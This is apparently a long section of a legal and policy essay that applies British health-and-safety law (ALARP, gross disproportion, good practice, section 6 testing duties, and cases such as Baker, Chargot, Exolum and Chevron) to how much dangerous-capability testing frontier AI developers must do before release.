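Offshore operators can draw on records of past fires and equipment failures to estimate the probability of an accident, but AI developers have no such records. Their estimates might be wrong by a factor of a thousand, so it would be a mistake to spend much time arguing over whether the disproportion factor should be 3 or 10.

HID told inspectors to apply the precautionary principle if there was good reason to think that serious harm might occur and the evidence was too uncertain for a cost-benefit analysis to rule out a measure with confidence. In practice, a firm should then adopt measures that looked reasonable at first sight.

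### Should firms use cost-benefit analysis at all?

Economists have long found the disproportion factor puzzling because a cost-benefit analysis already values safety at what people would pay for it, yet the ALARP principle requires firms to spend more than that. Jones-Lee and Aven (2011) try to resolve this apparent conflict in *ALARP*.

At a factor of 3, the platform operator spends £300,000 to avert 0.05 deaths. The economic objection is that if other precautions were available elsewhere at £2 million per death averted, the same money would avert 0.15 deaths, so insisting on the fire system could lead to more deaths. But this is true only if someone would spend the savings on safety, and an operator that avoids a £300,000 bill is at least as likely to pay the money to its shareholders.

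A factor above 1 also has a practical justification. The firm usually does the calculation, and it saves money if the estimated safety benefit is low. The workers bear the risk but don't receive the savings. A multiplier gives them some protection against optimistic estimates. The correction is crude because it applies equally to biased and unbiased estimates, but inspectors often can't tell them apart.

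Andrew Hopkins, an Australian sociologist who studies industrial disasters, is another critic. He has argued that risk management gives front-line decision-makers very little guidance and that firms should turn it into rules wherever they can. A platform manager deciding whether to restart a pump needs to know the rule, and a figure for expected deaths won't help.

HSE says that a cost-benefit analysis can't be the sole argument for an ALARP decision and can't be used to undermine good practice, and for many decisions it expects only a simple comparison. This seems sensible, because a calculation like the one for the platform can expose a weak excuse, such as a refusal to spend £50,000 on a measure worth £100,000, but is much less reliable for deciding exactly where a firm may stop adding safety measures.

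### Piper Alpha and the offshore safety case

Offshore operators now have to set out this reasoning before they start work, because of the disaster on Piper Alpha, an oil and gas platform in the North Sea. On 6 July 1988 the night shift started a pump without knowing that the day shift had removed its safety valve for maintenance. Gas leaked and exploded, and the fires that followed destroyed the platform and killed 167 people. Many of them died from smoke while waiting in the accommodation block to be evacuated.

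Lord Cullen, a Scottish judge, led the public inquiry and reported in 1990. Offshore safety had depended heavily on detailed rules enforced by the Department of Energy, which was also responsible for promoting oil production. Cullen recommended moving enforcement to HSE and requiring the operator of every installation to submit a safety case. The operator would have to identify what could cause a major accident and show that it had controlled the risks, including by giving the crew a refuge where they could survive a fire long enough to escape. Regulations made in 1992 put the new system into effect.

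Onshore chemical plants had moved in a similar direction after an explosion at Flixborough killed 28 workers in 1974. In *Experiences in ALARP Demonstration*, Rushton and Finch (2018) drew on their work as consultants to both industries. They explained that in the shortest acceptable case, the firm claims that good practice covers the whole activity and that it follows that practice. In a longer case, the firm identifies where good practice falls short, lists further measures, and either adopts each one or explains why not. Firms normally compare cost and benefit in words rather than numbers.

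Rushton and Finch noted that firms must, in effect, "get their defence in first" under the rules. A safety case is a dated record that the firm made Asquith's computation before any accident. But the record is of little use if nobody reads it. They described one safety report that was circulated only to the company's safety manager and the control room, and asked how the directors could have known what they were relying on. AI companies could easily have the same problem if the people who decide on a release never see the safety case for it.

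### How nuclear inspectors judge it

Nuclear inspectors rely on numbers less than the Sizewell B factors might suggest. ONR's *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP* describes gross disproportion as mainly a qualitative test of what more the firm could do to reduce the risk and why it shouldn't do it. A cost-benefit analysis can support the answer. For complex plants with serious hazards, ONR also expects a probabilistic safety analysis, which traces how combinations of failures could lead to an accident and estimates how likely each one is. The analysis should find weaknesses in the design as well as check the total against a target.

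ONR applies the same standard to every duty holder, whatever its size, and doesn't consider whether a firm can afford a measure. Under this approach, a small AI company couldn't do less testing than a large one just because it had less money. Inspectors accept that a firm can't do everything at once. They also consider speed, since a modest improvement this year may make people safer overall than a larger one that takes several years.

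A firm also cannot defend a risk by pointing to the wider benefits of its work, such as "keeping the lights on". ONR first decides whether the firm has reduced the risk to ALARP, counting only what is within the firm's control. If it hasn't, ONR decides how to respond, and can then take account of government policy or the chance that delay at one site will increase the risk at another. It may let an activity go ahead despite a small shortfall. Regulators can therefore give some weight to the harm from delay, which the Taskforce thought the legal test neglected, but only when deciding on enforcement.

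ONR's treatment of uncertainty is also relevant to AI. ONR normally expects cautious assumptions, but it warns that too much caution can be counterproductive. If an analyst assumes that a severe accident would overwhelm every possible safeguard, the calculation will show no benefit from adding another one. ONR therefore sometimes prefers a best estimate, with a check on what happens if the assumptions are wrong. It also says duty holders should consider reducing uncertainty through research or better data, so far as is reasonably practicable. This is about as close as the nuclear guidance comes to addressing when a firm should run another test.

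ONR does not use its risk framework for security decisions, because an "intelligent adversary" acts deliberately and numerical estimates of risk work less well than they do for many safety failures. It looks instead at the government's assessment of the threat, how attractive and vulnerable a target is, and what harm an attack could do. Much of what AI developers test for, including help with weapons and hacking, involves an adversary of this kind. Anyone who wants to apply nuclear disproportion factors to those tests should first explain why ONR's reason for excluding security decisions is wrong or doesn't apply.

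### Guidance under review

Most of this guidance is now under review. In June 2025 HSE said it was reviewing its ALARP guidelines for inspectors, which date from 2001, but did not intend to change the principles of the tolerability framework. In its current account of how it regulates, HSE says that those principles have not changed and that it still relies on them, although they are not guidance for duty holders.

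The nuclear changes go further. In draft Safety Assessment Principles that it consulted on over the summer, ONR (2026) renames the lower boundaries "Regulatory Focus Levels" and tells inspectors not to seek further improvements once a plant meets them. It also raises several of the levels for radiation dose. For members of the public, the level for yearly doses from normal operation would rise from 0.02 to 0.1 millisieverts, still a small fraction of the about 2.7 that the average person in Britain receives each year from all sources. The off-site level for accidents would rise from 0.01 to 0.1 millisieverts.

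These levels guide inspectors and are not targets for firms, so inspectors will probably stop asking for improvements sooner, while the legal duty stays the same. ONR planned to publish the final version by the end of 2026, but it intends to update the risk framework once it has the findings of the government's expert panel on tolerable nuclear risk, and may revise it again after that.

*Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule* (Brumfiel, 2026) reported that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission had proposed in July to abolish its 50-year-old requirement to keep radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable". ONR treats this phrase as meaning essentially the same as ALARP.

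## When is following good practice enough?

Most decisions about what is reasonably practicable involve no arithmetic. HSE tells its staff that they can settle the great majority by comparing a firm's precautions with those they would normally expect to see, which regulators call relevant good practice. For example, an inspector who finds a circular saw without a guard can ask why the firm hasn't fitted one, since other workshops do, without estimating how many injuries the saw will cause in a year.

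Firms benefit too, because a firm that has properly applied the right standard usually doesn't have to do more. A similar arrangement would be very useful to AI developers, because they wouldn't have to argue about the value of each extra week of testing. But it would need a standard for elicitation that a regulator or court would accept.

### What counts as good practice

HSE's *Assessing compliance with the law in individual cases* (2003), a guide for inspectors, defines good practice as standards for controlling risk that HSE has "judged and recognised" as satisfying the law when a firm applies them appropriately to a relevant case. Common practice in an industry therefore doesn't count as good practice until HSE recognises it. Good practice also doesn't have to be the best available. ONR reads "good" as "good enough" to reduce the risk to ALARP, and tells its inspectors that best practice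 goes beyond what the law requires.

ONR ranks the sources of good practice by the weight they would probably carry in court. Approved codes of practice come first because they have a special legal status. If a prosecutor proves that a firm ignored the relevant part of an approved code, the court will find the firm at fault unless the firm shows that it complied with the law in some other way. Guidance from regulators comes second. HSE says that its guidance is not compulsory, but that a firm following it will normally be doing enough. Other written sources, such as guidance from government departments, standards bodies and trade associations, come third. The unwritten but well-established practice of an industry comes last.

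A firm may use a different precaution if it can satisfy HSE that the substitute is at least as effective. For example, a factory might replace a fixed guard with a light beam that stops the machine when someone reaches in, but it would have to show that the beam protects workers at least as well. Similarly, an AI developer that replaced human expert testers with automated ones would have to show that the automated testers were at least as effective. It could have both test the same model and check that the automated testers found at least as much.

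Before recognising a practice, HSE must be satisfied that the practice has a clear scope and takes account of the risks, the sacrifice and the benefits. It prefers practices that eliminate a hazard or control it with engineering to those that rely on procedures and protective equipment. HSE settles these questions in discussion with employers, trade unions, trade associations and others, aiming for consensus. In effect, they weigh the risk against the sacrifice once for a common hazard, so that thousands of firms don't each have to do it themselves.

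### When good practice is only the start

This shortcut works less well for new technology and for accidents that could kill many people at once. In these cases, HSE expects a firm to follow good practice as far as it applies, ask what else would reduce the risk, and apply the gross disproportion test to each further measure. HSE calls this deciding from first principles. Common sense is often enough, as when a measure is cheap and clearly effective.

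When the consequences could be severe, HSE also gives more weight to sound engineering and operation than to arguments about the probability of failure. A developer with strong safeguards would therefore be in a better position than one that mainly argued that an attack was unlikely.

Good practice also changes. A new precaution may become cheap, or researchers may discover that a hazard is worse than they thought. HSE expects firms to review the available precautions from time to time, but accepts that bringing old equipment fully up to modern standards may not be reasonably practicable, even if a partial upgrade is. A developer still selling an older model might reasonably retest it on the most dangerous tasks with newer elicitation methods, without repeating every pre-release test.

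### Why a few careful firms do not set the standard

HSE warns its staff not to assume that a high standard is compulsory just because a few employers have adopted it. Those employers may want to be the best in their field, or may have promised their workers extra protection. Inspectors should not try to enforce such a standard until HSE has evaluated it and recognised it as good practice. A firm may drop a strict standard it set for itself and return to the accepted one.

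This seems right, because if every voluntary improvement raised the legal minimum, firms would have a reason not to make any and to discourage their competitors from making them. Under this approach, if one AI company spent six months on elicitation before a release, its rivals would not automatically have to do the same.

They might still find the example awkward, because section 40 requires the accused firm to prove its excuse. A company would struggle to prove that six months of testing was grossly disproportionate if a competitor of similar size did it routinely and stayed in business. The competitor's practice would be evidence of feasibility and cost, even though it was not a rule.

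### The nuclear industry tries to agree on "enough"

The nuclear industry has plenty of good practice to draw on but still has trouble using it. Nuclear regulators held a workshop on the subject in Manchester, and ONR's *Exploring Relevant Good Practice in the nuclear industry* (2025) explains that the government asked for the work because people sometimes misunderstood and misapplied the concept. In the Taskforce's example of the spent-fuel store, inspectors applied a lifting limit that may have been good practice for the reactor it came from but was not relevant to the new design.

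In November 2025 the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero (DESNZ) published nine principles for applying ALARP and its environmental counterpart, "best available techniques". It had drafted them with the nuclear industry and its regulators. DESNZ's *Ways of Working* (2025) begins with an overarching principle, that firms and regulators should consider all of a site's risks together and concentrate on actual harm. The nine principles beneath it are mostly about conduct:

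- Be flexible about how a firm demonstrates ALARP.
- Make sure both sides understand how regulators reach their decisions.
- Know the guidance, and be clear that it is not law.
- Start talking early and keep talking.
- Involve the right people, with clear roles.
- Communicate clearly.
- Take account of relevant earlier decisions.
- Oversee people and processes properly.
- Provide a way to get a second opinion or raise a concern.

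The document creates no new requirements. Its more useful part addresses industry's complaint that it was hard to tell when "enough evidence is enough". DESNZ says evidence should be proportionate to the risk, and that an order-of-magnitude estimate may sometimes replace a detailed analysis. If definitive good practice exists for a hazard and regulators have accepted it elsewhere, they should consider accepting it again without asking for new studies, provided it fits the circumstances.

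ONR's *Government, regulators and industry unite on new efficient regulatory principles* (2026) welcomed the principles and announced a team to review ONR's main policy documents and clear up misunderstandings about good practice. ONR followed this with the policy *Using relevant good practice in regulatory judgement* on 30 September 2026. According to ONR's summary, which nuclear-news reprinted below Wangmo's article, the policy emphasises that relevant good practice is a regulatory concept that the law does not prescribe. Inspectors may consider sources ranging from approved codes to international practice, including practice from outside the nuclear industry. ONR says the policy will make regulation more efficient without lowering standards.

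ONR's existing guide already stated that a regulator's view of good practice is likely to persuade a court, but that the firm could meet its duty in another way and the court has the final word. The 2026 change therefore seems to be mainly one of emphasis, intended to stop inspectors and firms from treating guidance as a set of rules.

The same guide allows a firm building a series of identical reactors to use the last one as a template, generally without reopening the old safety arguments, if the overall risks are low and the firm takes account of anything learned since. AI developers would have a weaker case for reusing their safety arguments in this way when they update a model, since they usually release a new model because it can do more than the old one.

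### How long does accepted practice protect a firm?

Official guidance can turn out to be too lax, as it did in *Baker v Quantum Clothing*. New Law Journal (2011) reported that Stephanie Baker worked for a knitting company for 18 years, until 1989, and suffered hearing loss and tinnitus. A 1972 government code of practice recommended a limit of 90 decibels, averaged over the working day. *New Judgment* (Matrix Legal Support Service, 2011) explained that the claims came from workers in Derbyshire and Nottinghamshire who had been exposed to between 85 and 90 decibels. Their employers had therefore stayed within the recommended limit, but the workers said it had not protected them.

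The employers won. In its press summary, the UK Supreme Court (2011) described the code as official and clear guidance on which a reasonable and prudent employer could rely until the late 1980s. That changed because a 1986 draft European directive proposed a lower limit. The trial judge found that the proposal became generally known in 1988, through a consultation document, and the Supreme Court upheld that finding. It also accepted that employers needed two more years to introduce protective measures, where the Court of Appeal would have allowed only six to nine months. The average employer was therefore not liable in negligence until 1 January 1990, at least three years after the draft directive appeared, and Baker had left her job in 1989.

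Two larger employers, Courtaulds and Pretty Polly, could not rely on the code for as long. According to Law Gazette's *Health and safety at work*, their greater resources and research, together with discussion of the European proposals, had led them to appreciate by 1983 that the 90-decibel limit was no longer acceptable. This knowledge made them liable, even though the code and the noise were the same for every employer.

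This result follows from the general test of an employer's duty, on which the justices agreed. Solicitors Journal's *Factory fit* traces the test to a 1968 case, Stokes v Guest, Keen and Nettlefold. It allows an employer to follow a recognised practice unless common sense or newer knowledge shows that the practice is clearly bad. Employers must keep reasonably up to date, and one with more than average knowledge of a risk may have to take greater precautions than the average employer.

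Leading AI developers look much more like Courtaulds than like an average knitting company. They employ many of the people who discover new elicitation methods, and they see results that outsiders don't. If a common protocol allowed 2 million tokens per task, but a developer's own researchers found that dangerous abilities often appeared only at 20 million, the developer could hardly defend a release by saying that it had followed the protocol.

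Unfortunately, under this rule a firm that investigates a risk may lose protection that a less curious firm keeps. English judges have partly dealt with this. In *Baker v Quantum Clothing Group Ltd*, Lord Mance quoted with approval Mr Justice Mustill's earlier view that an employer might be at fault for "an absence of initiative in seeking out knowledge". But Mustill added that courts should be slow to blame an employer for "not ploughing a lone furrow". A court would probably have little sympathy for an AI company that failed to run tests its competitors ran, but the company would have a better defence if nobody in the industry ran them.

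### Does AI elicitation have recognised good practice?

Testing can have recognised good practice. ONR counts testing schedules and methods of risk analysis as practices, alongside physical equipment. HSE also says that equipment suppliers can often meet their section 6 duties, which include testing, by following recognised standards.

However, no British safety regulator appears to have recognised any protocol for AI elicitation, and there is no approved code. AISI, a research body, has published a protocol but has no power to enforce it. AISI's work would probably fall in the third group of ONR's ranking, with guidance from government departments. So would guidance from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. METR is harder to place because it is an independent nonprofit, though a regulator could adopt its methods. A company's own framework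 would count for little except as evidence of what the industry normally does.

The published methods have much in common. AISI's protocol covers prompting, tools, repeated attempts and scaffolds. METR's elicitation guidelines of 2024 asked testers to separate a model's real failures from spurious ones, such as refusals or badly formatted answers, that modest extra work could fix. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 committed the company to testing models without the safety training that might hide a dangerous ability, and to considering what a realistic attacker could gain from scaffolding, further training and expert prompting. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 called for testing versions of a model that rarely refuse, and for using the best scaffolds then available.

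So there is fairly wide agreement that testers should get past refusals, give the model useful tools and have a realistic adversary in mind. A developer that did none of this could not plausibly claim to have followed common practice.

There is much less agreement on how much testing is enough. The two companies' policies described the adversary testers should imitate, but someone must still decide how many hours or tokens that adversary would use. Two developers could use the same techniques with different token budgets and reach opposite conclusions about whether a model has reached a threshold.

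A protocol would be more useful as a legal standard if it included a stopping rule. It could require testers to keep doubling the token budget until two doublings in a row each added less than two percentage points to the success rate. McFadyen and colleagues' medical tests would probably have met this rule, but their hacking tests probably would not. If the rule is not met, the protocol would also have to specify whether the developer should continue, or stop and assume that the model is dangerous.

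HSE also prefers measures that eliminate hazards. Elicitation may reveal that a model can explain how to make a pathogen more dangerous, but it doesn't remove that ability. Leaving the relevant papers out of the training data might prevent the model from acquiring it. A regulator that applied HSE's criteria to AI would probably recognise elicitation as one part of good practice, alongside measures that make the model safer to begin with.

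### What twelve safety frameworks promise

The companies' published frameworks are the closest the industry has to a shared standard for managing these risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve of them on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

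They also calculated that a company would score 51%, almost three times the median, if it adopted the best commitment that any of the twelve had made on each criterion.

| Part of the framework | Median score | Score with the best commitment on every criterion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% |
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 28% |
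| Overall | 18% | 51% |

The gap is widest for governance, which includes who makes decisions and who checks them. Companies can copy these arrangements from older industries. Copying each other would help them least with risk analysis, which includes deciding how much risk to accept and turning that decision into measurable thresholds. Stelling and colleagues suggest the necessary practices may still be in development. Every company scored below 25% on defining the risk it would tolerate, and thresholds often depended on words such as "severe" that had no measurable definition.

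These scores measure what companies promised in writing, and a company may do more or less than it promised. The scorers also used judgement, and gave credit more for making a commitment than for its quality. A low score is therefore weak evidence that a company tests badly, but better evidence that an outsider couldn't tell from its framework how well it tests. That would be a serious problem if a court wanted to use the framework as a standard.

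### Who should decide what is good enough?

On one view, shared practice is already forming, and a regulator could adopt the best of it. Stelling and colleagues argue that one company's commitment is evidence against claims that it would be impractical for others. A regulator wouldn't need to invent much, because at least one developer has already made each of the commitments behind the 51% score.

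HSE's warning about careful firms applies here, though. The 51% score combines the strictest promises of different companies, and no single company has made them all. A company may be able to afford any one of these promises even if the whole set isn't reasonably practicable. A regulator would have to compare the risk with the sacrifice before making the set a legal minimum, and the scores don't include costs.

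The opposing worry is that AI companies would set their own legal minimum. Without official guidance, a court might look at what developers usually do, and the median framework suggests that this would not be demanding. Several companies measure risk relative to their competitors, which Stelling and colleagues warn could lower standards across the industry. They also found that some companies had weakened commitments without clearly explaining why. HSE lets a firm relax its own strict standard, but only as far as a standard that HSE accepts, and AI developers in Britain have no such minimum.

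Industry can legitimately help to develop good practice. HSE develops it in discussion with employers, and nuclear companies helped to write the nine principles, but in both cases a regulator with its own experts can refuse to accept what the industry proposes. The knitting companies had likewise relied on a government department's code. A protocol that AI developers had agreed among themselves would probably protect them less well in court, especially if they had already found weaknesses in it through their own research.

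The worry about self-regulation therefore seems the more serious of the two, at least until a regulator takes on the job. The EU's Code of Practice already requires signatories to submit frameworks that meet set criteria. In Britain, the common elicitation methods are good enough to be a minimum, and a developer that skipped them should have to explain why. Following them would not justify stopping there, because HSE expects a firm with a new and potentially very dangerous technology to ask what more it could reasonably do.

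## Does British law require looking for risks as well as reducing them?

*Edwards* requires a firm to compare the money, time and trouble a precaution would take with the risk it would avert. A prop in a mine averts risk as soon as it is in place, but tapping the roof to check whether it is sound helps only if someone acts on the result.

Applied literally, the comparison would never require a firm to test for risks, because a test averts nothing by itself and any cost is grossly disproportionate to a benefit of zero. A court could avoid this absurd result by treating a test as a measure like any other and counting the harm that the result might lead the firm to prevent. Or it could treat testing as a precondition of the comparison, because a firm that hasn't looked for a risk can't say how large it is. Only the first approach would let an AI developer argue that more testing would be grossly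 disproportionate.

No British court appears to have chosen between these readings, so the best evidence is the wording of the legislation and some cases about what firms should have foreseen.

### The duty to test

Section 6 of the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 applies to anyone who designs, makes, imports or supplies an article for use at work. An AI model may or may not count as such an article. Section 6(1)(a) requires them to ensure, so far as is reasonably practicable, that the article is safe whenever someone at work sets, uses, cleans or maintains it. Section 6(1)(b) also requires them to arrange "such testing and examination as may be necessary" to perform that duty.

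The phrase "so far as is reasonably practicable" appears in paragraph (a) but not in paragraph (b). The drafters could easily have repeated it, as they did in paragraph (d), which covers telling customers about serious risks discovered later and contains both "necessary" and "so far as is reasonably practicable".

Even so, cost affects the testing duty indirectly, because a test is required only if it is necessary for performing a duty that is itself limited by reasonable practicability. Suppose the maker of a metal press wonders whether its guard will crack after ten years, and the only stronger guard would cost a grossly disproportionate amount. The maker wouldn't have to fit the stronger guard whatever a test showed, so paragraph (b) wouldn't require the test. The maker might still need the test to give customers adequate information, which is a separate duty. A lawyer could go further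 and argue that if finding a fault would cost £10 million, ensuring that the press is free of it isn't reasonably practicable either. HSE seems to read the section in roughly this way, since its summary for suppliers describes one general obligation, limited by reasonable practicability, that includes any testing needed to comply.

A court would probably decide whether a test was "necessary" by asking what the maker could have known beforehand, not what the test found. If the guard turns out to be sound, the press was safe without the test, but the maker had no way of knowing that. Paragraph (b) would add almost nothing to paragraph (a) if it covered only the tests that happened to find a fault.

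### The duty to do research

Section 6(2) is more demanding. Anyone who designs or manufactures an article for use at work must carry out or arrange "any necessary research", with the aim of discovering its risks and of eliminating or minimising them. The phrase "so far as is reasonably practicable" comes after the words "the discovery and", so it naturally limits the duty to remove risks but not the duty to find them. Parliament could have limited both by putting the phrase before "the discovery". Section 6(5) uses the same word order for manufacturers of substances, so the order is unlikely to be a mistake.

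This duty requires a designer to do the necessary research with the aim of discovering risks, so a designer who did all of that research and still missed a risk would not have broken this duty. Section 6(10) also excludes dangers that would arise only in a case nobody could reasonably have foreseen.

Section 6(2), unlike section 6(1)(b), doesn't specify what research must be "necessary" for, which makes the word harder to interpret. If research is necessary whenever it might reveal some foreseeable risk, a toolmaker could have to spend millions studying a minor injury such as a bruised thumb. A court would probably avoid that result. It might instead ask what a competent designer would need to find out before selling the product, and expect more research if the product could kill. Cost would have some effect on the answer, but the designer couldn't simply rely on the *Edwards* formula.

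A prosecution might be harder without the words "so far as is reasonably practicable". Section 40 makes the accused prove that doing more was not reasonably practicable, but it applies only to duties that contain such a qualification. Here, a prosecutor would arguably have to prove that the missing research was necessary. The prosecutor would also have to identify that research. In R v Chargot, the 2008 House of Lords case, Lord Hope contrasted the general duties in sections 2 and 3 with the "more particular measures" in sections 4 to 6, where the prosecution must specify what the accused failed to do. Against an AI developer, the prosecutor would have to name a missing test, such as one of hacking ability with a larger token budget, rather than just allege that testing was inadequate.

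Under section 6(6), nobody has to repeat tests or research that someone else has done, in so far as it is reasonable to rely on the results. A company that builds a product on another developer's model might therefore rely on that developer's tests, but this would be harder to justify if the company had given the model new tools or trained it further. Whether reliance is reasonable depends on how good the evidence is for the purpose, not on how much it would cost to repeat the tests.

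Under section 6(8), a customer's written promise to take specified safety steps can relieve a supplier of the duty in section 6(1)(a). For example, a press maker might sell a machine without a guard to a factory that undertakes to fit one. The subsection does not mention the research duty, so if section 6 applied to AI, a developer could perhaps leave some safeguards to a business customer but would still have to find out what the model could do.

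### The duty to assess risks

Regulation 3 of *The Management of Health and Safety at Work Regulations 1999* requires every employer to make a "suitable and sufficient" assessment of the risks to its employees, and of the risks to other people that arise from its business. The employer must do this "for the purpose of identifying the measures he needs to take" to comply with safety law.

The basic duty to assess risks doesn't mention reasonable practicability. An employer has to assess the risks before it can know which measures to consider. After the assessment, it can reject a measure as grossly disproportionate, but it can't skip the assessment because of what the measures are likely to cost.

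Failing to assess a risk is an offence in itself. In *C-T Aviation Solutions Ltd v Regina (Health and Safety Executive)* (2015), the Court of Appeal considered a prosecution over the death of a passenger run over by a lorry on a pedestrian crossing at Luton Airport. The airport's operator had been convicted under section 3 of the 1974 Act of exposing the public to risk and, on a separate count, of breaching regulation 3.

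However, an assessment doesn't have to involve testing. In an ordinary office, walking round to look for loose cables and blocked exits may be sufficient. An AI developer would have a weak case for relying on published research about similar models to assess a new model's hacking ability, given that Turtayev and colleagues tripled GPT-4o's score by changing the set-up. If reading about a model can't reveal its abilities even roughly, an assessment without elicitation is hardly sufficient. But regulation 3 doesn't specify how much elicitation would be enough.

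### What a firm should have foreseen

Sections 2 and 3, the general duties to employees and the public, do not mention testing. Whether they require a firm to look for risks depends mostly on how the courts treat dangers the firm did not foresee.

In R v HTM, two workers died on the A66 road when their equipment touched an overhead electricity cable. HSE wanted employers to take reasonable steps even against unforeseeable risks, as Thomas (2006) reported in *HSE loses appeal in unforseeable risks case*. The Court of Appeal disagreed. According to LCCSA's *R v HTM LTD (2006)*, the company could bring evidence that it had taken all reasonable steps to make the accident unlikely. The law firm CMS explains in *Health and Safety at Work Act* that this fits with *Edwards* because foreseeability affects how likely the danger was, and likelihood is part of the risk that the employer weighs against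 the sacrifice.

The decision in Chargot two years later was less favourable to employers. It concerned the death of Shaun Riley in January 2003, reported in SHP's *Lords' ruling confirms burden of proof lies with employers* (2008). He was driving a dumper truck, and nobody saw the accident or could establish how it happened. The House of Lords held that the prosecution didn't have to identify what the employer had done wrong. It had to prove that the employer had failed to ensure the worker's safety, and the death was enough to raise that case. Where nobody has been hurt, Lord Hope said, the prosecutor must identify the particular risk and prove it. This makes it harder to enforce sections 2 and 3 against a developer that has not tested its model, because testing may be the only way to get good evidence of the risk.

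The Court of Appeal extended Chargot in *R v EGS Ltd* (2009). A nine-year-old boy leaned through a gap beside an electric gate and pressed the exit button on the inside of the pillar, and the gate crushed him as it opened. The director of the company that installed the electrical parts had seen the gap but had not recognised it as a hazard. The trial judge stopped that part of the case, partly because he thought the risk was not foreseeable. The Court of Appeal reversed his ruling. It described a risk as a present danger that people may or may not appreciate, and held that the prosecution had to prove only that the risk was more than trivial or fanciful.

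R v Tangerine Confectionery (2011) partly reversed this. An employee was killed when he climbed into a sweet-making machine to unblock it. He had been instructed to switch it off first but had not done so. Tangerine, his employer, argued that it could not have foreseen such an inexplicable decision. *Sweet tangerine* (McManus and Balysz, 2011) explains that the Court of Appeal followed *Baker* in accepting that foreseeability helps determine whether a risk exists at all. But Tangerine lost its appeal, because the company only had to be able to foresee the general danger that the machine might crush someone, not the particular way it happened.

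Lord Justice Hughes said in that case that sections 2 and 3 impose "a duty on employers to think deliberately about things which are not obvious". His statement is the clearest judicial support for a duty to look for risks under the general sections. Veal, a solicitor who worked on the case, adds in the commentary *Controlled risks* that few risks are wholly unforeseeable once a firm stands back and thinks about them. But thinking is much less expensive than testing, and Hughes did not say when a firm has to move from thinking to testing.

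AI developers can easily foresee the main dangers, since their own safety frameworks list them. A developer could hardly call it unforeseeable that a capable model might help someone hack a company, even if nobody had predicted the exact prompt. A developer would have a better defence if the harm came from an ability that nobody in the field had thought of.

### Digging for a leak

A firm can also break the law while it is looking for a hazard. In 2016, thieves drilled into one of Exolum's underground fuel pipelines in Lincolnshire, and the company sealed the hole with a temporary clamp. In March 2018 it learned of more fuel in the groundwater. A four-hour pressure test was inconclusive, and only digging could show for certain whether the clamp was leaking.

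Exolum sent workers to dig while the pipe still carried petrol at about 55 bar, enough to force it through a hole at around 250 miles an hour. The company could have reduced the pressure and switched to diesel, which is harder to ignite. It did neither, even after the supervisor on site reported a strong smell of fuel and a probable leak. The clamp was only dripping when the workers uncovered it.

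In *Exolum Pipeline System Ltd v Health and Safety Executive* (2024), the company argued on appeal that there had been only "a risk of a risk". The Court of Appeal rejected this and refused permission to challenge the conviction, though it cut the fine from £2.3 million to £1.5 million. The court thought it was "pure chance" that the leak was not larger. The managers had not expected to find a serious leak, but the court considered this irrelevant because the existence of a foreseeable risk is an objective fact. A developer's sincere belief that its model was harmless would be irrelevant for the same reason.

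The expert witnesses agreed that a prudent firm would have changed the fuel and reduced the pressure as soon as it suspected a leak, while it prepared to dig. By the same reasoning, an AI developer that suspects its model has a dangerous ability should have safeguards in place while it investigates. Testing may also need precautions, such as an isolated network for a model with hacking tools.

### Later tests of the metal

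Exolum's pipe really was leaking. *Chevron*, decided six years earlier, shows what can happen when a suspected hazard turns out not to exist.

In April 2013, HSE inspectors visited Chevron's North Sea installation and concluded that corrosion had made the stairs and walkways to the helicopter deck unsafe. They served a prohibition notice, an order to stop an activity that an inspector believes involves a risk of serious injury. Chevron appealed, and that July it had the metalwork removed and tested. All of it passed the British Standard strength test except one panel, which an inspector had damaged by hitting it with a fire axe to see how corroded it was.

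HSE's inspector argued that the employment tribunal hearing the appeal should ignore these results, because nobody could have known them when he served the notice. The Court of Appeal in England had taken that view in an earlier case, but the UK Supreme Court unanimously rejected it in *HM Inspector of Health and Safety v Chevron North Sea Limited* (2018). The appeal was against the notice, not the inspector's opinion, so the tribunal had to decide whether the metal was dangerous in April 2013. It could use any relevant evidence, including later tests. Since the tests showed that there had been no risk, the notice had to be cancelled.

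Lady Black, who gave the judgment, said the inspector could be fully justified in serving a notice that a tribunal later cancelled. Inspectors often have to decide urgently and without complete information. A firm that ignores a notice commits an offence even if the notice is later cancelled.

*Chevron* is about whether a risk existed, and the court did not decide that later knowledge determines what a firm should have done earlier. Asquith's rule that the owner must make the computation before the accident still applies to what was reasonably practicable. Suppose a developer releases a model in January, and in July a new elicitation method reveals that it can write dangerous malware. If the model hasn't changed, *Chevron*'s reasoning suggests that a court could use the July test as evidence of what the model could do in January. The developer might still have a defence if it could not reasonably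 have known about the method in January.

The opposite case is more difficult. If a developer releases a model almost untested in January and tests in July show it to be harmless, *Chevron* suggests that there was never a risk. But the courts have also defined risk under the 1974 Act as the *possibility* of danger, and nobody could have excluded that possibility in January. The Court of Appeal didn't have to resolve this in *Exolum*, because the suspicion there was correct. Regulation 3 may avoid the problem, because a developer that had made no sufficient assessment in January would have broken it whatever the July tests showed.

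### Is testing a measure or a precondition?

Some of the evidence supports treating a test as a safety measure, required only so far as is reasonably practicable. The testing duty in section 6(1)(b) depends on a duty that has this limit, and HSE's summary applies the limit to both duties. ONR advises nuclear firms to consider reducing uncertainty through research so far as is reasonably practicable. On this reading, a developer could refuse another month of elicitation if the developer proved that the cost was grossly disproportionate to the harm the results might help to prevent.

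The evidence for a precondition is stronger, at least for the first stage of looking. Section 6(2) applies the qualification to removing risks but not to discovering them, and regulation 3 requires an assessment before the employer chooses its measures. The result in *Edwards* also supports this, since the Coal Board had never made the comparison. And to decide whether a test is worth its cost, a firm needs some idea of what the test might find, which it can't get without first doing some looking.

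The two readings can probably be combined. A firm must find out enough to estimate the risk sensibly, and can't avoid this by pleading gross disproportion. After that, it can weigh a further test much as it would weigh a further guard rail. A developer that had never tried to elicit hacking ability would therefore have no defence based on cost, but one that had already done a good deal of elicitation could argue that another month of it would be grossly disproportionate.

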